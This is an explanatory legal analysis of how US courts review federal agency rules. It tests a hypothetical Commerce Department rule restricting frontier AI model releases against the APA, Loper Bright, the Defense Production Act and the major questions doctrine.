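# Judicial Review and the Evidence US Agencies Need to Regulate Frontier AI

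## How courts review federal agencies and who has to prove what

In judicial review of agency action, a court decides whether a federal agency acted lawfully. This review matters a great deal in the United States because Congress tends to write broad regulatory statutes and leave the detail to agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Department of Commerce, whose rules bind companies directly. A company that objects to a rule can sue the agency, and a judge who agrees can cancel the rule. An agency that wants to restrict a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) should expect such a lawsuit, since developers have good lawyers and a lot to lose from a delayed release.

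The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how most federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Its review provisions apply unless another statute supersedes them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025).

To illustrate the doctrines, the rest of this analysis tests one hypothetical rule against a series of legal requirements. The example rule, issued by the Commerce Department under existing statutes, bars the release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation until federal testers find that the model gives no serious help with mass-casualty attacks.

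### From statute to final rule

An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, so the Commerce Department's lawyers would start by looking for a statute that covers the restriction. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what the statute means.

Once it had a statute, the department would normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking. It would publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invite public comments. Since the 1970s, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has also required agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposal so that commenters can challenge them. For the example rule, the department would have to publish much of the testing evidence, which it might prefer to keep confidential. Staff would then read the comments, revise the text and answer every significant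 objection in the explanation that accompanies the final rule. If the rule is significant, OIRA, a White House office that examines costs and benefits, reviews it before the proposal is published and again before the final version is. The process commonly takes more than a year, while AI developers replace their best models every few months.

The administrative record is all the studies, comments and memos that the agency had before it when it decided. Judges normally consider only this record.

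An agency with "good cause" may issue a rule at once without taking public comments, and a department worried about an imminent AI release would be tempted to do so. The Fifth Circuit's *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026), a ruling by the full federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, shows the risk. In 2021, three departments issued a rule without comments on how insurers calculate a benchmark price for out-of-network medical care. The rule required insurers to count every price in their contracts, including prices as low as $0 for services a doctor never performs. The government argued in court that nobody could practicably work out which services a doctor really provides. The judges called this a fair question but said the departments could have answered it by asking for comments, and found it "awkward, to say the least" to hear them complain of missing information.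 A Commerce Department that skipped comments on the example rule would invite the same reply if it told a judge that it could not know how well training computation tracks danger.

### Burden of proof, standard of proof, standard of review

People often run these terms together, and arguments about AI regulation go wrong as a result.

The burden of proof determines which side must prove a disputed fact and will lose if it doesn't. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases require evidence that the fact is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The standard of review is how closely a court checks a decision someone else has made.

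Suppose Commerce has to decide whether models above the threshold can seriously help a would-be attacker, and its officials read the test results and put the probability at 60%. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", they may find that the danger exists. A judge might read the same results and put the probability at 40%. That alone is no reason to overturn the finding, because the judge's task is to decide whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate to support it, and reasonable people can differ by that much.

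When a statute requires a formal, trial-like hearing, section 556(d) of the APA puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rule or order. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the proponent must show its claims are more likely true than not. Agencies now make few rules through such hearings. The APA sets no burden or standard of proof for ordinary notice-and-comment rules, so the pressure on agencies to justify them comes almost entirely from the prospect of judicial review.

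Judges presume that officials did their jobs properly, so a developer who sues has to show that the agency broke the law. The developer can do this without proving that its model is safe, for example by showing that a finding had no study behind it or that the agency ignored a serious comment. The agency cannot call witnesses to fix these problems in court, because judges look only at the record the agency compiled, much as an appeals court reviews a trial. The Congressional Research Service calls this the "appellate model". In practice, then, the agency also carries a burden, which it has to meet before anyone sues.

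The example rule keeps a model off the market until testers find that it provides no serious help, so inconclusive tests count against the developer. To justify the rule, the department would still need a record showing why uncertainty about a model should count that way.

### The grounds for striking down a rule

Section 706(2) of the APA lists six grounds on which a court "shall" hold agency action unlawful and set it aside. The official text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011). Each ground concerns the agency's authority, procedure, facts or reasoning.

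| Ground in § 706(2) | Question | How it could arise with the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law | Reasoning, and facts where there was no formal hearing | The department never explained why it drew the line at that amount of computation |
| (B) Contrary to constitutional right | Authority under the Constitution | A developer argues that publishing a model is protected speech |
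| (C) In excess of statutory authority | Authority under the statute | No existing statute lets Commerce hold back a domestic release |
| (D) Without observance of required procedure | Procedure | The department withheld test results that commenters needed |
| (E) Unsupported by substantial evidence | Facts, after a formal hearing | Applies only if a statute calls for such a hearing or for this test |
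| (F) Unwarranted by the facts, where the court may try them afresh | Facts, as the judge finds them | Very unlikely to apply |

Ground (A) is the most important in rulemaking cases. The Supreme Court set out the usual modern version of this test in *State Farm* (1983), and courts use it to review an agency's factual support as well as its logic. Substantial evidence, the phrase in ground (E), means evidence a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a finding. In a 1984 opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the two tests require the same amount of factual support, so an agency with weak evidence gains little by avoiding a formal hearing.

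How closely a court reviews an agency's decision depends on whether the challenge concerns law, facts or policy. Judges now decide questions of law afresh and owe the agency's interpretation respect at most, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024). They still defer to agencies on facts and policy. An agency with excellent evidence but doubtful statutory authority is therefore in a weaker position than one with clear authority and middling evidence.

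### Only the reasons given at the time

Courts judge a rule only by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule. The principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert it into shares of the new company. The commission said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required the refusal, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. The government's lawyers offered a better argument, based on the commission's experience with reorganizations, but the justices would not consider it because the commission had not relied on it.

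The commission then reached the same result, this time giving its own policy reasons, and the Court upheld the decision in 1947. A loss under *Chenery* often delays an agency without preventing it from adopting the same policy.

The rule still allows government lawyers to elaborate on a reason the agency has already given. In the Texas case, the air ambulance companies accused the government of inventing a justification after the fact for leaving one-off contracts out of the benchmark price. The Fifth Circuit rejected the accusation because it found the same argument in the government's brief and the 2021 explanation.

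This restriction matters more for AI than for most fields because evidence about AI goes out of date so quickly. If the Commerce Department justified the example rule by the danger of biological weapons, and new studies then weakened that case, its lawyers could not defend the rule by citing cyberattacks instead. They also could not normally supplement a thin record with alarming test results obtained a month after the rule was published. The department would have to put those results in a new record and explain its decision again.

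### Who can sue, and when

To sue an agency, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court order could remedy. A developer clearly has standing if the example rule keeps its model off the market. A safety group that thinks the threshold is too lenient would have a harder time, because it would have to show that the leniency injures its members in some specific way.

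The action must also be final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), that means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A final rule meets this test, but a proposed rule does not. A rule issued without comments also meets it, as Judge Andrew Oldham noted in a separate opinion in the Fifth Circuit case. A letter telling a developer that it may not release its model would very probably qualify too, while a tester's interim report probably would not.

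Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue under the APA, and until 2024 many courts counted from the day the agency issued the rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, a truck stop that opened in 2018 joined a lawsuit in 2021 against a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The lower courts dismissed the case as too late. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the six years start when the rule first injures the plaintiff. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, warned of a "tsunami of lawsuits". The law firm Crowell & Moring is less alarmed, noting that later challengers still have to win their cases and that earlier rulings upholding a regulation keep at least persuasive weight.

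An AI company founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule from 2027, unless the underlying statute sets a shorter deadline, as some do. The court would still review the rule on the 2027 record. An agency should write its explanation for someone who may read it years later and know how things turned out.

### What a court can order

Section 705, in the chapter of the U.S. Code titled *Judicial Review*, lets a challenger ask the court to postpone a rule's effective date while the case continues. For a frontier developer, the decision on that request may matter more than the final judgment, which could come after the model in question is obsolete.

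If the challenger wins, the court ordinarily orders vacatur, which cancels the agency's action. A vacated rule has no legal force, so nobody has to obey it, whether or not they sued. On the traditional view, which the Congressional Research Service sets out, the challenger only has to prove that the rule is unlawful to obtain vacatur. To obtain an injunction, which orders officials to do or stop doing something, the challenger must also show a harm that other remedies cannot cure and that the order serves the public interest.

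Courts sometimes send a flawed rule back to the agency to fix and leave it in force in the meantime, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. A judge who thought the danger was real but the example rule was badly explained might well do this, though the department could not count on it. In the Texas case, the government warned that cancelling the benchmark rule would cause chaos, and the Fifth Circuit replied that the APA contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle".

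On October 14, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, issued August 11, 2026, and decide whether the APA authorizes "universal vacatur" of unlawful rules and, if so, when (No. 26-491). Supreme Court Report's docket-tracking page, *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026), listed November 13 as the due date for a response. The site's statistical model estimated a 76% chance that the Court would take the case. No grant or denial had come to light by early December 2026, so vacatur remains available for now.

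The Justice Department officially adopted the government's argument in 2018, and the Biden administration's solicitor general pressed it before the Supreme Court in 2022. Judge James Ho laid out much of it in the Fifth Circuit case, while accepting that his court's precedent pointed the other way. On this view, courts exist to settle disputes between parties, and a universal order helps people who never sued. Section 706 tells judges to "set aside" unlawful action, which could mean ignoring it when deciding the case at hand, and section 703 lists remedies without including vacatur. Universal relief also favors challengers, because the government has to win every case and they need to win only one. In 2025 the Court accepted similar reasoning in *Trump v. CASA* and sharply limited nationwide injunctions, though Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2025) stress in *Federal Administrative Law* that the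 majority expressly left the section 706 question open.

The government's position conflicts with a great deal of practice. The Congressional Research Service estimates that courts have vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946, and it traces the words "set aside" to a 1906 railroad statute that paired them with "annul". Chief Justice John Roberts called the government's position "fairly radical" in 2022. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has raised what looks like the hardest problem for it, which is that some plaintiffs complain that a rule is too lax toward somebody else. An order protecting only the plaintiff does not help them, because the agency does not regulate them. The truck stop in *Corner Post* was one such plaintiff, since the Federal Reserve's rule limited what banks could charge it.

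If the government wins, the result would "give more flexibility to the executive branch", according to Aditya Bamzai, a University of Virginia law professor quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026). Agencies could keep enforcing a rule against everyone except the plaintiffs, possibly for years. Under the example rule, the largest developers would lose little beyond time and fees, because only a handful of companies train models at the frontier and each can afford its own lawsuit. But a smaller company that crossed the computation threshold would stay bound until it sued too. A safety group that proved the rule unlawfully weak might win its case and still get no useful order.

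## Finding a statute that authorizes the restriction after Loper Bright

When a developer challenges the example rule, the judge will first ask whether any statute lets the Commerce Department hold back a model. Judges used to accept any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. Since June 2024, an agency has had to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one.

### Chevron's two steps

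The old approach, known as Chevron deference, came from the Supreme Court's *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), a dispute over the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Companies needed a permit to build or modify a stationary source of air pollution. Under President Reagan, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat an entire plant as one source, so a company could replace equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group challenged this definition. The Court found that Congress had not settled the question and upheld the EPA's definition.

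The Court also set a test for later cases. At step one, the judge asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, everyone had to follow its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and accepted any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have chosen. The Court reasoned that filling gaps in a statute involves policy, and that agencies have expert staff and answer to an elected president. Later decisions also presumed that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve it.

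Suppose a judge thought a statute probably did not cover the release of AI models but found the text unclear. Under Chevron, the department would have won if its contrary reading was reasonable.

### Why the Supreme Court abandoned it

The Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. A 1976 law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, require fishing boats to carry observers. Congress named three groups that must cover the cost, and Atlantic herring boats were not among them. In 2020 the service approved a rule that made herring boats pay too. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20%. The D.C. Circuit found the statute unclear and deferred to the service.

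The justices overruled Chevron by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets deferential tests for policy choices and findings of fact but none for questions of law, and Roberts took the omission as evidence that courts should decide those questions without deferring to agencies. He also rejected the presumption that Congress intends agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. Congress may leave a statute unclear because nobody foresaw the problem or because language is imprecise, and neither gives an agency the power to settle the meaning. When two private companies disagree about an unclear statute, the judge works out the best reading. Roberts saw no reason to do anything else when one of the parties is an agency, and wrote that if a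 reading "is not the best, it is not permissible".

Because the decision rests on the APA rather than the Constitution, Congress could in principle restore deference in a particular statute. But Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Chevron also violated the separation of powers. In *After Chevron* (2024), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin see a hint in the majority opinion that Congress could not take the power to interpret statutes away from judges. An AI statute that ordered courts to defer would probably face a constitutional challenge.

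### What survived

Rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain good law, including the one about the EPA's bubble. A challenger cannot overturn such a ruling just by arguing that the court relied on Chevron. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, examined two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under Chevron and found that agencies seldom reversed their readings of statutes, though Roberts had complained that the doctrine let them keep doing so. The protection for old rulings does not help the Commerce Department, since no court upheld a restriction on releasing AI models during the Chevron years.

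Judges may also still give weight to an agency's opinion. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), employees wanted pay for time they had spent waiting on call, and the Supreme Court consulted guidance from the federal official who administered the wage law. The guidance did not bind the Court. Its weight depended on how thorough and well reasoned it was and whether the agency had been consistent. Roberts endorsed this approach in *Loper Bright* and added that an agency's reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, conclude from the Court's following term that the justices now treat this respect as little more than those two traditional rules of interpretation. (Mulvey was counsel for the fishermen.)

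A department that claimed for the first time that a 1950 statute lets it license AI would do badly on both counts. It could expect more respect for a reading based on technical facts within its expertise, such as how publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) differs from selling online access to it.

Express delegation is the most valuable source of agency discretion left after Loper Bright. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice, the judge has to respect that choice. Roberts cited a law that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the commission's own regulations define it. He also cited statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". *Chevron's Legacy* (Sohoni, 2025) points out that Congress need not use a set formula.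 But a lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* says that a general power to make rules is not enough by itself; the grant has to include some discretion.

### Sorting law, fact and policy

A court reviewing an agency's rule now decides questions of law for itself but still defers to the agency on findings of fact and policy choices.

In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026), a law professor who represented the *Loper Bright* fishermen at an earlier stage of the case, argues that judges should answer three questions in order before applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test from *State Farm*. They should ask whether the agency has any power to act, then how far that power extends, and then whether Congress could constitutionally delegate that much power. He warns that if judges start by asking whether the agency behaved reasonably, they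 will defer to it on the law without noticing.

He illustrates this with an imaginary statute that lets the EPA require a "reasonable number" of cleaning devices on each smokestack at a coal plant. Industry practice is five to ten. If the EPA demands a million, it has exceeded its authority, and the judge doesn't need to consider its reasons. If it demands 20, the judge has to work out the limits of "reasonable" from the text. If 20 falls within those limits, choosing 20 over 12 is a policy decision, and the judge should strike it down only if the EPA failed to explain it sensibly.

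The Supreme Court did something similar in *Seven County* (2025), a case about a new railroad in Utah. The law required a "detailed" environmental statement, and the Surface Transportation Board had written one of more than 3,600 pages. The justices said that courts decide what "detailed" means, but told them to be very deferential to the board's decisions about which details a particular project needs.

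Bolinder thinks *State Farm* review should be just as deferential everywhere. His historical account supports this view, but he may be too optimistic about how courts conduct that review today. The day before *Loper Bright*, the Court temporarily blocked an EPA air-pollution rule because the agency had not adequately answered a comment. Even if a court agrees that a statute authorizes an agency's AI rule, the agency should still expect the court to read its explanation closely.

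### The trouble with mixed questions

Many disputes can't be sorted this way. In the 1940s, one agency had to decide whether a railroad was a "producer" of coal if it burned coal from mines it had arrangements with. Another had to decide whether newsboys were "employees". Even if the parties agreed on all the facts and on the dictionary definition, someone would still have to decide whether the facts fit the word. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact.

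The Supreme Court deferred to the agencies in both of those cases. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts described them as fact-bound decisions and said the Court had been inconsistent about deferring even then. He did not make clear how judges should handle such questions today. Justice Elena Kagan raised the possibility in her dissent that courts might still defer when law and fact are entangled, though she doubted the majority meant that. Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected the idea in a separate opinion that no other justice joined.

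In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (*Arizona Law Review*, 2025), Desai expects deference to survive here. He compares the problem to a negligence trial, in which the judge explains the legal standard and the jury decides whether the defendant acted reasonably. Courts divide that work by who is better placed to do it, and he thinks they will treat agencies the same way. He also cites the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. It never gave the patent office *Chevron* deference on certain legal questions, but its judges still had to argue about which questions were legal.

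Bolinder worries that an agency can relabel almost any legal question as a mixed one. In July 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island upheld the herring rule again in a companion case to *Loper Bright*. The judge relied partly on a clause that allows measures "necessary and appropriate" for conserving the fishery, and concluded that it gave the service wide discretion. Bolinder calls this Chevron's second step under another name. He has a good point here, because the service's knowledge of herring doesn't help determine whether Congress let it charge fishermen for observers.

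He prefers an Eighth Circuit decision from the same year on the Federal Communications Commission's media ownership rules. The judges looked up "competition" in a dictionary, then let the commission decide how much competition to take into account because Congress had left that decision to the agency. But they interpreted "modify" for themselves and rejected the commission's reading.

### "Critical technology" and "unreasonable risk"

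The same sorting would apply to the phrases that an AI agency is likely to rely on.

The Defense Production Act has two definitions of "critical technology". The general one includes any technology that the President designates as essential to the national defense. Congress has plainly delegated that choice, so a judge would have little left to interpret. The other definition applies to reviews of foreign investment and refers to existing lists, such as the export-control lists. An AI model meets this definition if it falls within one of those lists, and courts would not defer to a creative reading of the definition by the government.

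If a statute used the phrase without defining it, the court would have to decide whether "technology" includes a model's weights and whether "critical" means valuable to the country or dangerous to it. The ordinary meaning is closer to "valuable", which is awkward for a department that wants to keep the technology off the market. Whether a given model can do what the department fears would be a question of fact.

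"Unreasonable risk" appears in federal laws on chemicals and consumer products. A judge decides whether the phrase covers harm a criminal causes with the product, and whether "unreasonable" means the agency must weigh benefits against danger. How much a model improves a novice's chances of growing a pathogen is a question of fact, and the judge should defer to the agency's finding if the evidence is adequate. Requiring testing before release, rather than monitoring afterward, is a policy choice.

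The hardest remaining question is whether a risk is unreasonable if, for example, testers find that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 4%. On Desai's account, the department would get considerable latitude because the answer depends on expertise. Bolinder would have the judge first determine the outer limits of "unreasonable" and then let the department choose within them. Under either approach, the department could improve its position by explaining why it considers that increase too large and keeping this explanation separate from its argument about what the statute means.

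### The Defense Production Act

No existing federal statute clearly authorizes the example rule. The most promising candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry toward military needs. Most of its powers expire unless Congress extends them, as it has many times, so the department's lawyers would first check that the provision they want is in force.

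Title I of the Act lets the President put defense contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities as he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have delegated much of this power to the Commerce Department. The government could make a respectable argument that Title I authorizes the restriction. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, "appropriate" is one of the flexible words Roberts mentioned, and the department's own regulations provide for allocation orders requiring a company to stop making something.

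To allocate something, however, normally means to direct a limited supply to the people who need it most. Before using this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant disruption. A trained model is easy to copy, and the department wants to withhold it because it is dangerous, not because the army is short of it. A judge looking for the best reading of the Act would probably conclude that Title I does not cover this restriction. The department's case would be harder still because courts require clear authorization for powers of vast significance.

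Section 705 of the Act gives the government broad power to collect information, including for studies of the country's industrial base. President Biden used the Act in an October 2023 executive order to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter on training runs above that threshold, including ones planned for the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The department could then have asked how a company protected its model weights and what its safety tests had found. The department had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

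Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who generally favors relying on existing laws, wrote in *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that the Act "unambiguously allows" such reporting. That may be slightly too confident, since a developer could reply that safety-test results have little to do with industrial capacity. But the section largely lets the President decide whether information is needed, so the government would have had the stronger argument, though no court ruled on the question.

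The power to demand reports does not include the power to forbid a release. Ball was more concerned about informal pressure. Officials who receive a company's reports could reply by email that they dislike a safety practice, or that the company should wait until after an election to release its model. Only the company would have standing to sue, and Ball was unsure on what grounds it could.

The other candidates each cover something near the example rule:

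| Statute | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 721 | Foreign takeovers of US businesses and some smaller foreign investments | An American developer releasing its own model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Transactions involving foreign interests in property, once the President declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Purely domestic sales, and many exchanges of informational materials |
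| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Exports, and transfers to foreign persons | Use by Americans at home |
| The laws governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce | Research, measurement and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk | Any power to make a developer submit to tests or wait for the results |
| Laws on unfair business practices, toxic substances and consumer products | Deceptive or harmful conduct, chemicals, and goods sold to consumers | A general license for AI models; other agencies also administer these laws |

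The department could not solve the problem by combining these statutes. If one lets it test models that companies volunteer and another lets it stop certain exports, it still has no power to prevent an American company from releasing an untested model to American customers.

### How agencies have fared in court

The counts published so far point in different directions, largely because researchers have counted different things.

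*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reviews the first six months after the decision, when courts cited it more than 400 times. Lower courts invalidated new agency rules in almost 84% of the cases that involved them, but invalidated agency orders and other actions much less often. The 84% figure is the most worrying one for a department that wants to write a new rule, though it covers a short period and many of those rules would have been vulnerable under Chevron too.

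The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* (2026) covers lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. The center, which supports stronger regulation, found that agencies won 57% of the time, compared with about 70% in the Chevron years. It counted a win when the court accepted the agency's reading of its statute, whether or not the rule itself survived, although the two usually went together. That is the right measure for deciding whether a statute authorizes a restriction. The comparison with the Chevron years is rougher because the mix of cases and the administration defending them have both changed.

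Sohoni quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who guessed soon after the decision that a 3% or 4% increase in the rate at which courts reject agency actions would be surprisingly small, and a 30% or 40% increase shockingly large. If the center's figures are right, agencies went from losing about 30% of these disputes to losing 43%. Measured in percentage points, that increase is about 13, which falls between Sunstein's two bounds.

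Justice Department lawyers give a less alarming account. According to Thomson Reuters, one from the department's tax litigation branch told a conference that agencies' win rates had been "pretty consistent". *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports a department attorney's statement in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Both claims could be consistent with the center's figures, since winning 57% of cases is still winning most of them. But the department represents the agencies in court, and tax disputes may not be a good guide to cases about new rules for a new technology.

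Counting citations can also mislead. Legalytics' *Chevron's Swan Song* used 313 decisions that examined *Loper Bright*, but the first 13 were Supreme Court orders sending cases back for reconsideration, which neither side had yet won. *Loper Bright* may also affect which rules agencies write and which ones companies challenge, and win rates don't measure either effect. *Deference Realities* (2026) notes that researchers have little direct evidence that *Chevron* or any other deference doctrine changes who wins.

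### How much has changed

Kagan predicted that courts would play a commanding role in every area of regulation, including the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." Some supporters of the decision want it to have large effects. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the fall in agencies' win rate as a sign that judges are doing their job again.

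Desai believes both camps exaggerate. He thinks the Court mainly wanted to declare that judges have the last word on the law, and left them enough room, through delegation and Skidmore respect, to reach most of the same results as before. He notes that many American states and most comparable English-speaking countries already did without Chevron and still have active regulators. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. Even the Center for Progressive Reform describes an emerging consensus that Loper Bright has affected outcomes less than people expected.

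Ball takes a position in between. He agrees with Loper Bright and thought its effects might take years to appear, but he expects it to make existing laws harder to apply to AI and to produce inconsistent rulings from different judges. He also doubts that courts are eager to decide how those laws apply, because the Supreme Court has often avoided hard cases about the internet.

The dispute over net neutrality shows that replacing *Chevron* with *Loper Bright* can decide a case about technology. For years the dispute was about whether broadband was a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under the Communications Act. The D.C. Circuit applied *Chevron* and upheld the first classification in 2016 and the second in 2019, because it found both readings permissible. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright*, decided that broadband was an information service, and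 struck down the Federal Communications Commission's latest net neutrality rules. The commission would have had a good chance of winning under *Chevron*.

Desai's argument works best when an agency has clear authority over a subject and has to apply a loose term to complicated facts. But to defend the example rule, the Commerce Department would first have to show that Congress gave it any power over domestic releases, which is close to a pure question of law. It would probably have lost this argument under *Chevron* too, because a licensing system for AI models is so far removed from the Defense Production Act. *Loper Bright* matters more for less ambitious measures, such as mandatory reporting of safety tests, where the department's reading is plausible but a judge might still prefer another.

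## Testing the rule against the major questions doctrine

If the Commerce Department persuaded a judge that the text of the Defense Production Act could cover the example rule, developers would invoke the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast economic or political significance. *Loper Bright* already requires the department to have the best reading of the statute, but even with a reading that would win an ordinary case, the department could lose because Congress did not clearly authorize the rule.

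### Four cases that built the doctrine

| Case | Power the agency claimed | Scale | Statutory words the Court found too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | To regulate tobacco products | An industry whose products killed more than 400,000 Americans a year | "Drugs" include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | To make large employers require vaccination or weekly COVID-19 tests | 84 million workers | "Safe and healthful working conditions" |
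| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | To shift the country's power generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs | "Best system of emission reduction" |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | To cancel student loans | $430 billion of debt | "Waive or modify" loan rules during an emergency |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a strong textual argument in *Brown & Williamson*, because nicotine plainly affects the body. But the agency had said for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding. The justices concluded, by five votes to four, that Congress would not have given the FDA power over such an important industry in so "cryptic" a way.

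Six Supreme Court justices voted to block the vaccination rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 2021, reasoning that people catch COVID-19 at home and at sporting events as well as at work. OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health measure in its half-century of existence. But on the same day, the Court let the Department of Health and Human Services require vaccination for millions of health-care workers, also under general statutory language. That department already set infection-control rules for hospitals. A measure can therefore affect millions of people and still be upheld if it resembles what the agency normally does.

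*West Virginia* was the first majority opinion to use the term "major questions doctrine". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had traditionally based emission limits on what an individual plant could achieve with better equipment. In 2015 it set them by assuming that utilities would replace coal power with gas, wind and solar. The Court, again divided six to three, noted that the EPA had found this power in a little-used part of the Clean Air Act and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs.

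The student-loan case depended on a 2003 law that lets the Secretary of Education adjust loan rules for people affected by a war or national emergency. Earlier secretaries had used it for modest changes, such as waiving paperwork. President Biden's administration tried to use it to cancel debt after the pandemic, and the Supreme Court ruled against the administration six to three.

### The signals judges look for

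Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave the most orderly account of the doctrine in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. A court first asks whether the government is claiming a power of major economic and political significance. The Court has never set a dollar threshold. If the power is major, judges look for signs that Congress did or did not mean to grant it:

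- The agency has discovered a new power in an old statute, especially one that Congress wrote to solve a different problem.
- The agency never read the statute this way before, or said that it lacked the power.
- The subject lies outside the agency's usual mission and expertise.
- The agency relies on vague words or a minor provision. Judges often say that Congress does not hide elephants in mouseholes.

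Failed legislation can add to the suspicion, as it did in *West Virginia*. Kavanaugh also stressed that Congress doesn't have to name the exact power, so a general phrase can be clear enough if history and context support it. Justice Neil Gorsuch accepts roughly the same list but warns against treating it as a checklist. An agency acting clearly within its expertise can still lose if nobody has used the statute that way in decades.

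### The tariff decision

President Trump declared national emergencies in 2025 over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president facing a foreign threat "regulate … importation". Most Canadian and Mexican goods faced a 25% tariff, and goods from every trading partner faced at least 10%. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued. By the time the case ended, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

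On February 20, 2026, the Court held six to three that the 1977 Act does not authorize any tariffs. The six justices agreed that tariffs are taxes and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. They also agreed that the government could not point to any statute in which "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. When Congress does let presidents impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually limits the rate, duration or procedure. No earlier president had used the Act to impose tariffs.

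Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, cited the government's own estimates that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, sums far larger than those at stake in the student-loan program. He concluded that the president needed clear authorization to claim such a power and did not have it. Because this part of the opinion had only three votes, it is a plurality opinion and does not bind lower courts as a majority opinion would.

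Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Act lists nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of foreign transaction. Kagan paired each verb with each kind of transaction to get 99 possible presidential actions, and observed that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue. Jackson also cited committee reports that described the power as one to control or freeze foreign property.

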